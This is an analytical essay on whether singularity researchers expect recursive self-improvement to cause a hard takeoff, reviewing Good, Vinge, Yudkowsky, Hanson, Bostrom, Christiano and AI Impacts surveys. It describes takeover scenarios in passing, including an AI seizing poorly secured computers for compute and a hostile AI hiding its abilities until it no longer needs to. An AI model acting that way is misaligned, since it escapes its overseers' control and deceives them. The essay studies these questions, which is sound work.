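# Recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff: do most singularity researchers think the outcome would be settled?

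## The claim and its parts

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build a more capable AI, which is then better at building the next one. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about the possibility since the 1950s. If the process is strong enough to make AI capability grow faster and faster, writers call it an intelligence explosion. "Singularity" is a looser term for much the same idea. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, describes a singularity as a hypothetical time when progress becomes extremely fast and the world changes radically, and notes that people have used the term inconsistently.

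The speed of the change is a separate question. In a hard takeoff, also called a "fast takeoff" or "foom", AI rises from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months, too fast for people to correct its course. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades, which leaves people time to respond.

People often say that most singularity researchers expect a hard takeoff, in which an AI that begins to improve itself very quickly pulls far ahead, and that this will settle the outcome. The blogger Noah Smith made part of this claim in September 2026, in his preface to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. Smith wrote that there is a "widespread belief" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and AI safety people that AI will get better at improving itself until a fast takeoff follows, but he cited no survey. He calls himself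 agnostic about the belief and doubts that the question matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. Naam rejects the belief, having calculated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly opens by observing that "a lot of people seem to believe" a foom loop is more or less inevitable once AIs approach human capability. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a June 2026 feature in Hindustan Times, also covers the outcome, which Smith leaves out. It reports a fear that humanity's fate passes to the machines when recursive self-improvement starts. But it attributes that fear to "AI doomers" and says in the same paragraph that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits,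 at least at first.

The full claim runs together four statements, any of which could be true while others are false:

1. AI will come to improve AI with little human help.
2. This loop will speed up enough to cause a hard takeoff.
3. A hard takeoff would settle who or what controls the future.
4. Most singularity researchers believe all of this.

What most researchers believe about AI is a separate question from what AI will do, how fast, and with what result. A good poll could establish what most researchers believe even if every respondent turned out to be wrong, but no measurement of AI progress can.

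### From automation to a hard takeoff

Many conditions must hold for an automated self-improvement loop to become a runaway one, as a calculation published by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 shows. The philosopher David Chalmers repeats it in *The Singularity* (2010). The calculation assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once AIs do the designing, each doubling of their speed also halves the calendar time needed for the next one. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the whole endless series fits into four years.

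This loop runs away because every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, because the designers found the easy improvements first. Each doubling still makes the AIs work twice as fast, but the second takes 36 months, the third 54 and the fourth 81. Progress slows down, even though AIs do all the work in both cases.

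Even in the runaway case, where the first doubling takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, getting from human speed to about a thousand times human speed takes ten doublings and just under four years. That would count as a soft takeoff if measured from human level, but a hard one if measured from thirty-two times human speed, because the last five doublings take about six weeks. If the first doubling took two months, all ten would fit into four months, which is hard from either starting point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper, uses the term "generation time" for the length of one full round of the feedback loop. According to its abstract, the loop might produce an explosion "under certain conditions". For capability to grow towards a vertical asymptote, becoming infinite at a finite date, the generation time has to approach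 zero rapidly.

Speed is a crude measure of capability here. Chalmers distinguishes the two, noting that a machine does not become more intelligent just by thinking the same thoughts faster, and that an explosion in either could happen without an explosion in the other.

Some researchers have accepted recursive self-improvement but rejected a hard takeoff. According to AISafety.info, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicted a slow takeoff, one that starts gradually and becomes very fast only later. His November 2026 forecasts are much faster. Conversely, Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of foom, has come to think that ordinary work by human engineers may produce leaps in capability big enough for a hard takeoff before any AI starts improving itself.

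The starting point, "little human help", is also a matter of degree. Building a new AI model takes theorists, programmers, systems engineers, and people to find training data and test for safety. The Hindustan Times feature gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, a job AI may not be able to do for some time. A loop could be nine-tenths automatic and still be held up by the human work in the remaining tenth. Economists call such a slow or scarce input a bottleneck.

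### From a hard takeoff to a settled future

A hard takeoff leads to a settled future only with a further premise, about the size of the lead or about the AIs' aims. For example, three rival companies might automate their research within weeks of each other, using similar methods, and each go from human-level to far superhuman AI in a single summer. If the AIs did what their makers told them, no company could dictate to the other two, governments would still have their armies and courts, and who ended up in charge would depend on what all of them did next. If one company were a year ahead, or if the AIs pursued aims of their own, the takeoff could be just as fast but the outcome might be quite different.

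More than 20 people signed a recent paper warning about the automation of AI research, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. According to the Russian newspaper MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), they fear that a state could turn a modest lead, for instance in cyber operations, into a decisive one, and that the chance to act may disappear once an intelligence explosion begins. But they call these consequences uncertain and note that technological breakthroughs may take time to put into practice because somebody has to build the supply chains.

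"Settled" also needs a definition. Some writers mean a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to dominate all others. Others mean that humanity as a whole loses control. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes "a point of no return" at which people who lose control of AI systems can never regain it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that humanity could "de facto lose control over the future" during 2027, which he considers realistic though unlikely. In both senses, the outcome is settled once the people and AIs out of power can no longer change who or what controls the future.

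On that definition, a settled outcome can be good or bad, and it can be unpredictable. The definition also allows that what people do before the takeoff decides the outcome, which is the view much of the older literature takes.

### Good's argument and Vinge's version

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to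 tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that proviso.

Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but his premises do not specify when it would arrive, or whether machines would then need a week or forty years to leave people far behind. In Chalmers's reconstruction, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. By "soon after" he means within decades. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and he notes that some people would say days for the last step, but his argument does not depend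 on either, so one can accept all of his premises and still expect a soft takeoff.

Good did not regard the result as fixed, either. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that an "explosion" would follow once a machine could design a better machine. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers, which suggests he thought human choices could affect the outcome.

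The bleaker conclusion about control is older than Good's papers. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject).

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the speed to the loss of control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, forecasts the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. Vinge takes over Good's mechanism and adds a timescale. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he sees no reason why it would not create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". From the human point of view this would be "an exponential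 runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps in the blink of an eye. He calls the event a singularity because our models of the world stop working there. He says he can offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what happens a month or two afterwards, or a day or two. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

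Of the early writers, Vinge comes closest to the claim people repeat today, but even he leaves two possibilities open. The first is that the singularity might never come. Hardware progress might level off because nobody manages to automate the design work behind it, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway. If the singularity can happen, he expects competition to bring it about, whatever laws governments pass. The second is that people can influence how it begins. Because they start the process, he wrote, "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions".

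### Who is a singularity researcher?

"Singularity researcher" is not an established profession. Chalmers observed in 2010 that academics had mostly ignored Good's article and that the later discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute.

The people in that discussion did not share a doctrine either. Yudkowsky divided them into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that supports his work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and others hold that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. Vinge holds that the future is unpredictable once there are minds smarter than ours. Good and Yudkowsky himself expect a chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar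 size. Yudkowsky complained that people combine these views even though their strong forms contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099 has assumed that no intelligence explosion will change it before then. Of the three strong forms, only the chain reaction is a prediction of a hard takeoff.

To check what "most singularity researchers" believe, one therefore has to pick a population. At least five groups could be meant:

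- authors who have published on the singularity, who know the arguments best but would seldom have written about the idea if they thought it empty;
- people who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks;
- machine-learning researchers in general, who know how AI research gets done, though most have had no particular reason to study takeoff speeds;
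- AI safety specialists, many of whom chose the work because the danger already seemed real to them;
- staff at the leading AI companies, who see results that nobody else sees. Their employers profit from excitement about AI, and for that reason Hastings-Woodhouse advises taking their predictions with a grain of salt.

A majority in one of these groups is weak evidence about the others, and Smith's sentence about a widespread belief covers researchers, entrepreneurs and safety people together. There is no known survey of any of these groups on the whole claim, and no known original source for the statement that most of them believe it.

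Some narrower findings could easily be exaggerated when repeated. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which all but two of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 rated this a "severe and urgent" risk. The experts strongly agreed that an explosion is possible, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten could say the same. The kind of explosion Good described may also take decades, and the reported answers don't establish who would be in control afterward.

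## What the main writers on the singularity have argued

No poll covers the whole claim, so published writing is the closest thing to a record of what singularity researchers believe. Books and long debates also include the reasons and conditions behind a view, which poll answers seldom do. Nearly all the best-known writers expect AI to improve AI, but they disagree about how fast that would happen and whether one project or the whole economy would drive the acceleration.

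### Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky made his case at length in November and December 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades and would happen inside a single project. He expected that project's AI to end up far smarter than anything else around, and thought it could deliver decades' worth of new technology in a short time.

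Yudkowsky starts by observing that evolution built the human brain, and human brains then produced farming, science and computers, but none of those inventions has redesigned the brain, so today's researchers have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Progress sped up anyway because each discovery made others possible. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would also be improving its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky thinks this is such a sharp break with the past that past growth rates are a poor guide.

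In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the December posts, Yudkowsky put the difference into two equations. Let y be capability, t time and m a constant. If a researcher of fixed ability does the work, capability grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the AI's own capability does the work, the rate of growth depends on the level already reached, dy/dt = my, and capability grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). The difference is like that between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. A real AI would have many such loops feeding one another. Yudkowsky argued that the whole chain would either peter out, because improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or "go FOOM". For a soft takeoff, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to keep the process at a pace people could follow. He called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to fall within it.

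The equations don't establish that, because m can take any value, as one reader replied under the post. Capability doubles about once a year if m is 0.7 per year and about once a day if m is 0.7 per day, and nothing in the equation makes the second more likely than the first. Yudkowsky's answer to a similar complaint was that the human timescale is a tiny part of all possible timescales, so a process with no reason to run on that timescale probably won't. But a reader pointed out that AI development does have a reason to start on a human timescale, since humans do the early work and for a time afterwards the AI still needs the human economy to build its parts. Yudkowsky himself doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively.

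He also expected sudden gains in resources. An AI whose progress had almost stalled might take over poorly secured computers on the internet, or rent a bigger cluster, and multiply its computing power by ten thousand. Even if that made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would run on the larger system. Writers call such a store of untapped resources an overhang.

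In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report, Yudkowsky recast the problem as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement produces. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron in a pile of uranium produces. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Enrico Fermi's first reactor ran at a k of 1.0006 in 1942 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was slow because the reaction depended on the small share of neutrons that arrive late. A pile that reached the same k without them would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on generation time as well as on k.

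Yudkowsky then described three futures. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and delays are short, self-improvement becomes explosive, because the AI can rewrite its code or rent hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a large k comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each step up in intelligence was not much harder than the last. Natural selection produced these gains blindly and inefficiently, without itself improving, so designers who become more intelligent as they work should progress faster and faster. Yudkowsky also sees no reason why improvement should become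 hard just above the human level, because human thinking has many visible flaws.

The fossil evidence is suggestive, but applying it to software requires a large inference. Yudkowsky concedes that the most impressive data come from a single species, that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over the period, and that evolving a mind almost certainly differs in difficulty from engineering one. Hanson had already objected to the point about flaws, writing that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

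Yudkowsky argues in the 2013 report that an AI that has mastered molecular manufacturing would be so far ahead that what happens next would depend mainly on its preferences. The outcome could be good or bad, and people could influence it only by designing the AI well beforehand. He is less firm about speed than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the climb to superintelligence "might be months or years", or days or seconds. In December 2008 he had said that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument", though that is longer than most people mean by a hard takeoff. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. If the takeoff lasts that long, his conclusion depends more on secrecy and a large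 lead than on speed.

### Hanson's singularity without a single winner

Yudkowsky noted that most critics of the foom scenario disputed that it would be "fast", while Hanson disputed that it would be "local". Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and carry on in private until it can take over most industries. He argued that nobody would invest in it without very good evidence. The nearest real case he could find was that of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it displaced hardly anything, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of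 builders and users.

Hanson thought minds probably improve mostly by accumulating knowledge and small modules. If AI does too, rival developers can copy, buy and share these, and the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A lone AI could pull away only by finding a dense series of deep insights into how to organise a mind. Twenty such insights, each doubling its effectiveness, would make it about a million times (six orders of magnitude) more effective, but Hanson estimated that taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He pictured some years of work to reach the critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI gained molecular manufacturing.

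Yudkowsky also wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun each other than that AIs as a group won't outrun humanity, so Hanson's argument might hold among AIs and still leave people unprotected. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. His reply is a claim about politics, and past growth rates provide little evidence for or against it.

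Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky thought that the field agreed with Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote in 2008 that Yudkowsky's scenario needed growth far faster and more sustained than "the vast majority of AI researchers, growth economists" or most other specialists would estimate. He cited no poll and was arguing against Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky's replies disputed only the size of the growth and did not address the remark about the majority. In a 2011 debate, Hanson called the foom scenario "a small chance that's worth looking into" and said he was glad that Yudkowsky was working on it.

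Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the singularity, bases its forecast on two past changes in the growth rate. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years after they took up farming. Since industry arrived, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. The first change multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and the second by about 60. If a third change were of similar size, Hanson wrote, the economy would double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months.) If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, he forecast, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

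Hanson's forecast depends on machines that can do most mental work as well as people can. He expected these to be emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains. Factories could produce such workers far faster than families can raise and educate children. The workers would get cheaper as computing got cheaper, and as their numbers grew, more effort would go into improving computers. The forecast does not require any machine to become smarter than a person. Hanson expected most people to lose their wages but to live comfortably if they owned even a small share of the growing wealth. He also thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone.

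Hanson's historical pattern rests on two jumps, or four if one accepts his more speculative early ones, and no theory predicts how big the next should be. *Singularity part 2*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, treats the size of the next jump as the key issue and as a matter of guesswork. Hanson was also more tentative than his printed article suggests. In its opening, he expects a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called this a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, in which such a change "may" come and would be just as dramatic as the earlier ones.

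### Bostrom on takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides takeoffs from human-level AI into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is roughly the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself. Each gain in ability then adds to the effort behind the next one, and growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

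Bostrom gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers can copy an AI, edit it and run it on more hardware. An AI that learned to read at machine speed could also absorb a library. Following Yudkowsky, he suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small next to the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so an AI could cross the human range quickly. He cannot rule out a slow takeoff, but thinks people should take a fast or moderate one quite seriously, partly because a fast one could leave a single project dominant.

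Several readers found this chapter unconvincing in *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong group discussion of it. One called its case for faster takeoff "weak", arguing that spare hardware and unread books help only once and that developers would probably have used up both on the way to human-level AI. It is hard to see how an AI could read very fast without having already read most of the internet. Later practice supports that objection, since companies now train language models on a large part of the internet long before the models can do research. Another reader defended Bostrom, arguing that if an AI is already far faster than people and remembers far more, it will be well beyond them overall once its reasoning matches theirs.

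### Four slower ascents

Kurzweil is probably the most famous singularity writer, and he does not expect a hard takeoff. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, sixteen years later. He based these dates on smooth trends, above all in computing, and he expects people to merge with their machines along the way.

Yudkowsky objects that a trend like this depends on who is doing the research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an argument he had, at least semi-hypothetically, with Kurzweil. If minds thought a million times faster than humans, they would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, so Yudkowsky asks why their next generation of chips should still take a year and a half. This is a fair question for Kurzweil, though such minds would still have to wait for factories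 and experiments.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence, takes a position between Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's. He doubts the five-minute takeoff of popular imagination but finds it reasonable to expect AI to go from human to superhuman level in about five years, which he calls a "semihard" takeoff. During that time, companies and governments might spread the AI's software through society, and legislators and rival firms would have a chance to act. Still, Goertzel's semihard takeoff is only three years longer than the slowest foom that Yudkowsky said would be enough for his argument, and the two men differ more on what people could do with the time.

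J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has written on nanotechnology and AI, argued in *Engineering Utopia* (2008) that scenarios in which an AI becomes superhuman overnight are circular. To redesign its own hardware, software and supply chain in a few days, a new AI would have to outperform all the specialists who now do those jobs, so the scenarios assume the superhuman ability that self-improvement is supposed to explain. Hall thought a young AI would do better to specialise in whatever it did best, earn money, and buy the rest on the market. He argued that an AI that made everything for itself would fall behind, because the whole world works on improving the products on sale.

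The charge works against an AI with the abilities of one clever person, but less well against thousands of copies of that AI, each trained in a different speciality, and Hanson's own forecast assumes that copies are cheap. Yudkowsky would also deny the premise. In his 2013 report, he argues that an explosion would require far less than even Good's starting point, a machine beyond any human. Neither reply defeats Hall's advice to buy on the market. As long as buying is cheaper than building, an AI that follows this advice will progress at a rate that depends on its suppliers' progress.

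The philosopher and futurist Max More raised a different difficulty in his essay *Singularity Meets Economy*. He began with a few AIs of human ability running at very high speed. They would still have human limitations and would rely on people to get things done. If they all worked on making minds smarter, progress would speed up, but More saw no reason for it to jump. Even a real superintelligence would have to work through slow human organisations to change anything physical, so the old rules would not disappear "overnight or even within years". His argument is about how fast the world would change, and it does not settle who would end up in charge. An AI could become superhuman in a weekend and still need years to get permits, deliveries and construction crews.

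### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

By 2018 machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, and Hanson's version of a gradual transition seemed less relevant. Paul Christiano reformulated the gradual view in a post called *Takeoff Speeds*. He proposed testing it by whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten notes that world output currently doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Output can later double in a year or less, since the test concerns only whether the world gets several years of obvious upheaval first.

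Christiano expects a slow takeoff because inventors can usually make a slightly worse version of a new thing slightly earlier, and that version is still useful. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to be speeding up research before any AI is great at it. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

In a late 2021 debate over the test, Yudkowsky objected that economic output might not reflect progress in AI. Regulators could keep capable AI out of the economy, and he has said, apparently in earnest, that AI may destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI with hostile aims would also have reason to hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. AI could therefore progress smoothly while growth statistics stayed flat until the end.

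Second, he doubted that progress would be smooth. Over hundreds of millions of years evolution made animals somewhat cleverer, and then a modest change to an ape's brain led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Similarly, a tiny increase in k, from 0.999 to 1.001, changes the result completely. He accepted that something mediocre would come before something great, but asked how long before. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building crude AI, a very short time by evolution's standards. He thought the comparable interval for AI might be a month, or an hour.

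Christiano's answer to the ape example is the strongest point either he or Yudkowsky made. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities went unrealized until they arose by chance. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities and take any easy improvement they can find, so fewer large gains remain. Yudkowsky partly agreed that AI's path should therefore look different, but denied that this made a gradual path the one to expect. Astral Codex Ten sided with Christiano, arguing that after a long run of gradual progress, predicting a sudden huge jump requires positive evidence.

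The debate moved its audience somewhat towards Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users still gave Christiano's version a 69 percent chance of being right, about four points less than before the debate. In an informal survey by one reader, Rafael Harth, the median response, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), rose from 5 to 7.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet, because Yudkowsky also expects steady growth until catastrophe. They settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This slightly favours Yudkowsky's view, but a school mathematics contest is weak evidence about what happens once AI can do AI research.

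### The positions side by side

Some of these writers have since changed their views. Yudkowsky allows for large leaps without self-improvement, and he now finds it more plausible that AI could spend a while at or somewhat above human level before any foom. He is no more optimistic about the outcome, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano warned in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, which is much more urgent than his earlier forecasts but not a retraction of his test. Kurzweil repeated his dates of 2029 and 2045 in 2024. There is no known reversal on takeoff speed by Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel, Hall or More in 2025 or 2026, so their views are coded from older texts. Adding Good, Vinge and Chalmers makes eleven writers, whose views compare as follows.

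| Writer | AI will improve AI with little human help | This will cause a hard takeoff | A hard takeoff would settle who or what controls the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Unclear: no timescale | Unclear |
| Vinge | Yes, if the singularity happens at all | Yes | Yes, though people set the initial conditions |
| Chalmers | Yes, unless something prevents it | Unclear: "within decades" | Unclear |
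| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the AI's preferences |
| Bostrom | Yes | Leans yes: fast or moderate | Leans yes |
| Kurzweil | Yes | No: about 16 years | Unclear |
| Goertzel | Yes | No: about five years | Unclear |
| Hall | Partly: it would buy most improvements | No | Unclear |
| More | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Hanson | Yes, through emulated people | Unclear: forecasts output, not intelligence | Only if one AI pulls ahead alone, which he doubts |
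| Christiano | Yes | Probably not: about one chance in three | Unclear |

The published work of these eleven writers shows no consensus on the claim. Only Vinge and Yudkowsky hold all three views outright, and Bostrom leans that way. Five of the eleven reject a hard takeoff or think it less likely than not. Most of them expect AI to improve AI, so counting everyone who expects that as a believer in a hard takeoff would greatly overstate the number of believers. The last column is mostly "unclear" because writers who doubt that a hard takeoff will happen rarely say what would follow if it did.

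Eleven well-known writers are not a representative sample, so these totals don't show how common each view is among researchers. Replacing three of them with Yudkowsky's colleagues would change the totals. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, Hanson describes an economy that could grow a millionfold in two years, and someone who cares only about speed might well count him as a believer in hard takeoff.

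Published writing also under-represents people who think there is nothing to the idea. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he knew of nobody who had defended the view that self-improvement would fizzle out "seriously and at great length", which he suspected was a selection effect. A few people have since done so, including Naam in 2014 and later the philosopher David Thorstad. Others who expect a fizzle are counted only if someone asks them.

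## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest series of surveys that ask AI researchers about an intelligence explosion. It polls researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, few of whom specialise in the singularity.

In the first survey, in 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied, a response rate of 21 percent (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The second drew 738 replies from about 4,271 people, or 17 percent (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). For the third, in October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and offered each of them $50. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, or 15 percent (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

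All three surveys asked what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three questions dealt with an intelligence explosion. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of the three, so only about 300 people answered each in 2023.

### What respondents expect after HLMI

One question comes fairly close to asking about a hard takeoff. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. In 2023 the median answers were 10 percent and 60 percent.

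A hard takeoff would take days to months, so anyone who expected one to follow HLMI should have given a high probability on the two-year question. Half of the respondents gave 10 percent or less. In the 2016 survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent, so about three quarters of those respondents put the chance at 25 percent or lower, and only a small minority thought such a fast rise more likely than not. The answers were this low even though the question defined "vastly better" broadly, as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no more capable than the first HLMI would count if it cost a hundredth as much to run.

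Respondents also estimated how likely it was that the global rate of technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result of machine intelligence. The median answers in 2023 were 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty. In 2016 the middle half of the two-year answers ranged from 5 to 50 percent, so roughly a quarter of respondents thought such a speed-up was at least as likely as not.

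The remaining question asked how likely an argument about AI progress was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could then, in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was "about even chance (41–60%)" in all three surveys, but answers varied widely.

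| Is the argument broadly correct? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The 2016 paper called explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not overall expect "something like a rapid acceleration of progress" but gave it substantial credence. In the journal version, published in October 2025 under the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote instead that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion.

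The preprint's wording fits the numbers better. The median respondent gave an 80 percent chance that AI would make technological progress ten times faster within thirty years, so most respondents expect a speedup that many people would call an intelligence explosion. They are less sure that it would happen in the first two years.

### How an even chance turns into a majority

In the 2023 survey, 29 percent of respondents called an intelligence explosion "likely" or "quite likely", 24 percent answered "about even", and 47 percent called it "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". People often report this as "53 percent of AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is likely", which counts the "about even" answers as "likely". Counting them as "unlikely" instead, for a total of 71 percent, would be equally misleading.

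AI Impacts' own summaries make it easy to conclude, wrongly, that a majority of respondents thought the argument was likely to be correct. AI Impacts accurately reported in 2022 that 54 percent considered the argument's chances "about even", "likely" or "very likely", but there is no majority without the "about even" answers. The 2024 preprint has a similar sentence about a majority since 2016. A chart in the journal version also labels 0–20% "quite likely" and 81–100% "quite unlikely", the reverse of what respondents saw.

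The median answer in 2023 was "about even", but only narrowly, since 47 percent of answers fell below that band. With 299 answers, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so another sample of the same researchers might well have had a median of "unlikely". In 2016, exactly half the answers were "about even" or higher, and half were "unlikely" or lower.

### Questions nobody asked

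The argument about tenfold progress does not describe a hard takeoff. If technology advanced ten times faster, the world would get a decade's worth of inventions every year. That would be an extraordinary upheaval, but it could last for years and leave people some time to respond. Goertzel, who envisions a five-year takeoff, could call the argument "quite likely" without changing his view, and so could Christiano, whose slow takeoff also involves very fast growth. Someone else might accept that AI will speed up research, doubt the factor of ten, and still call the argument "broadly correct".

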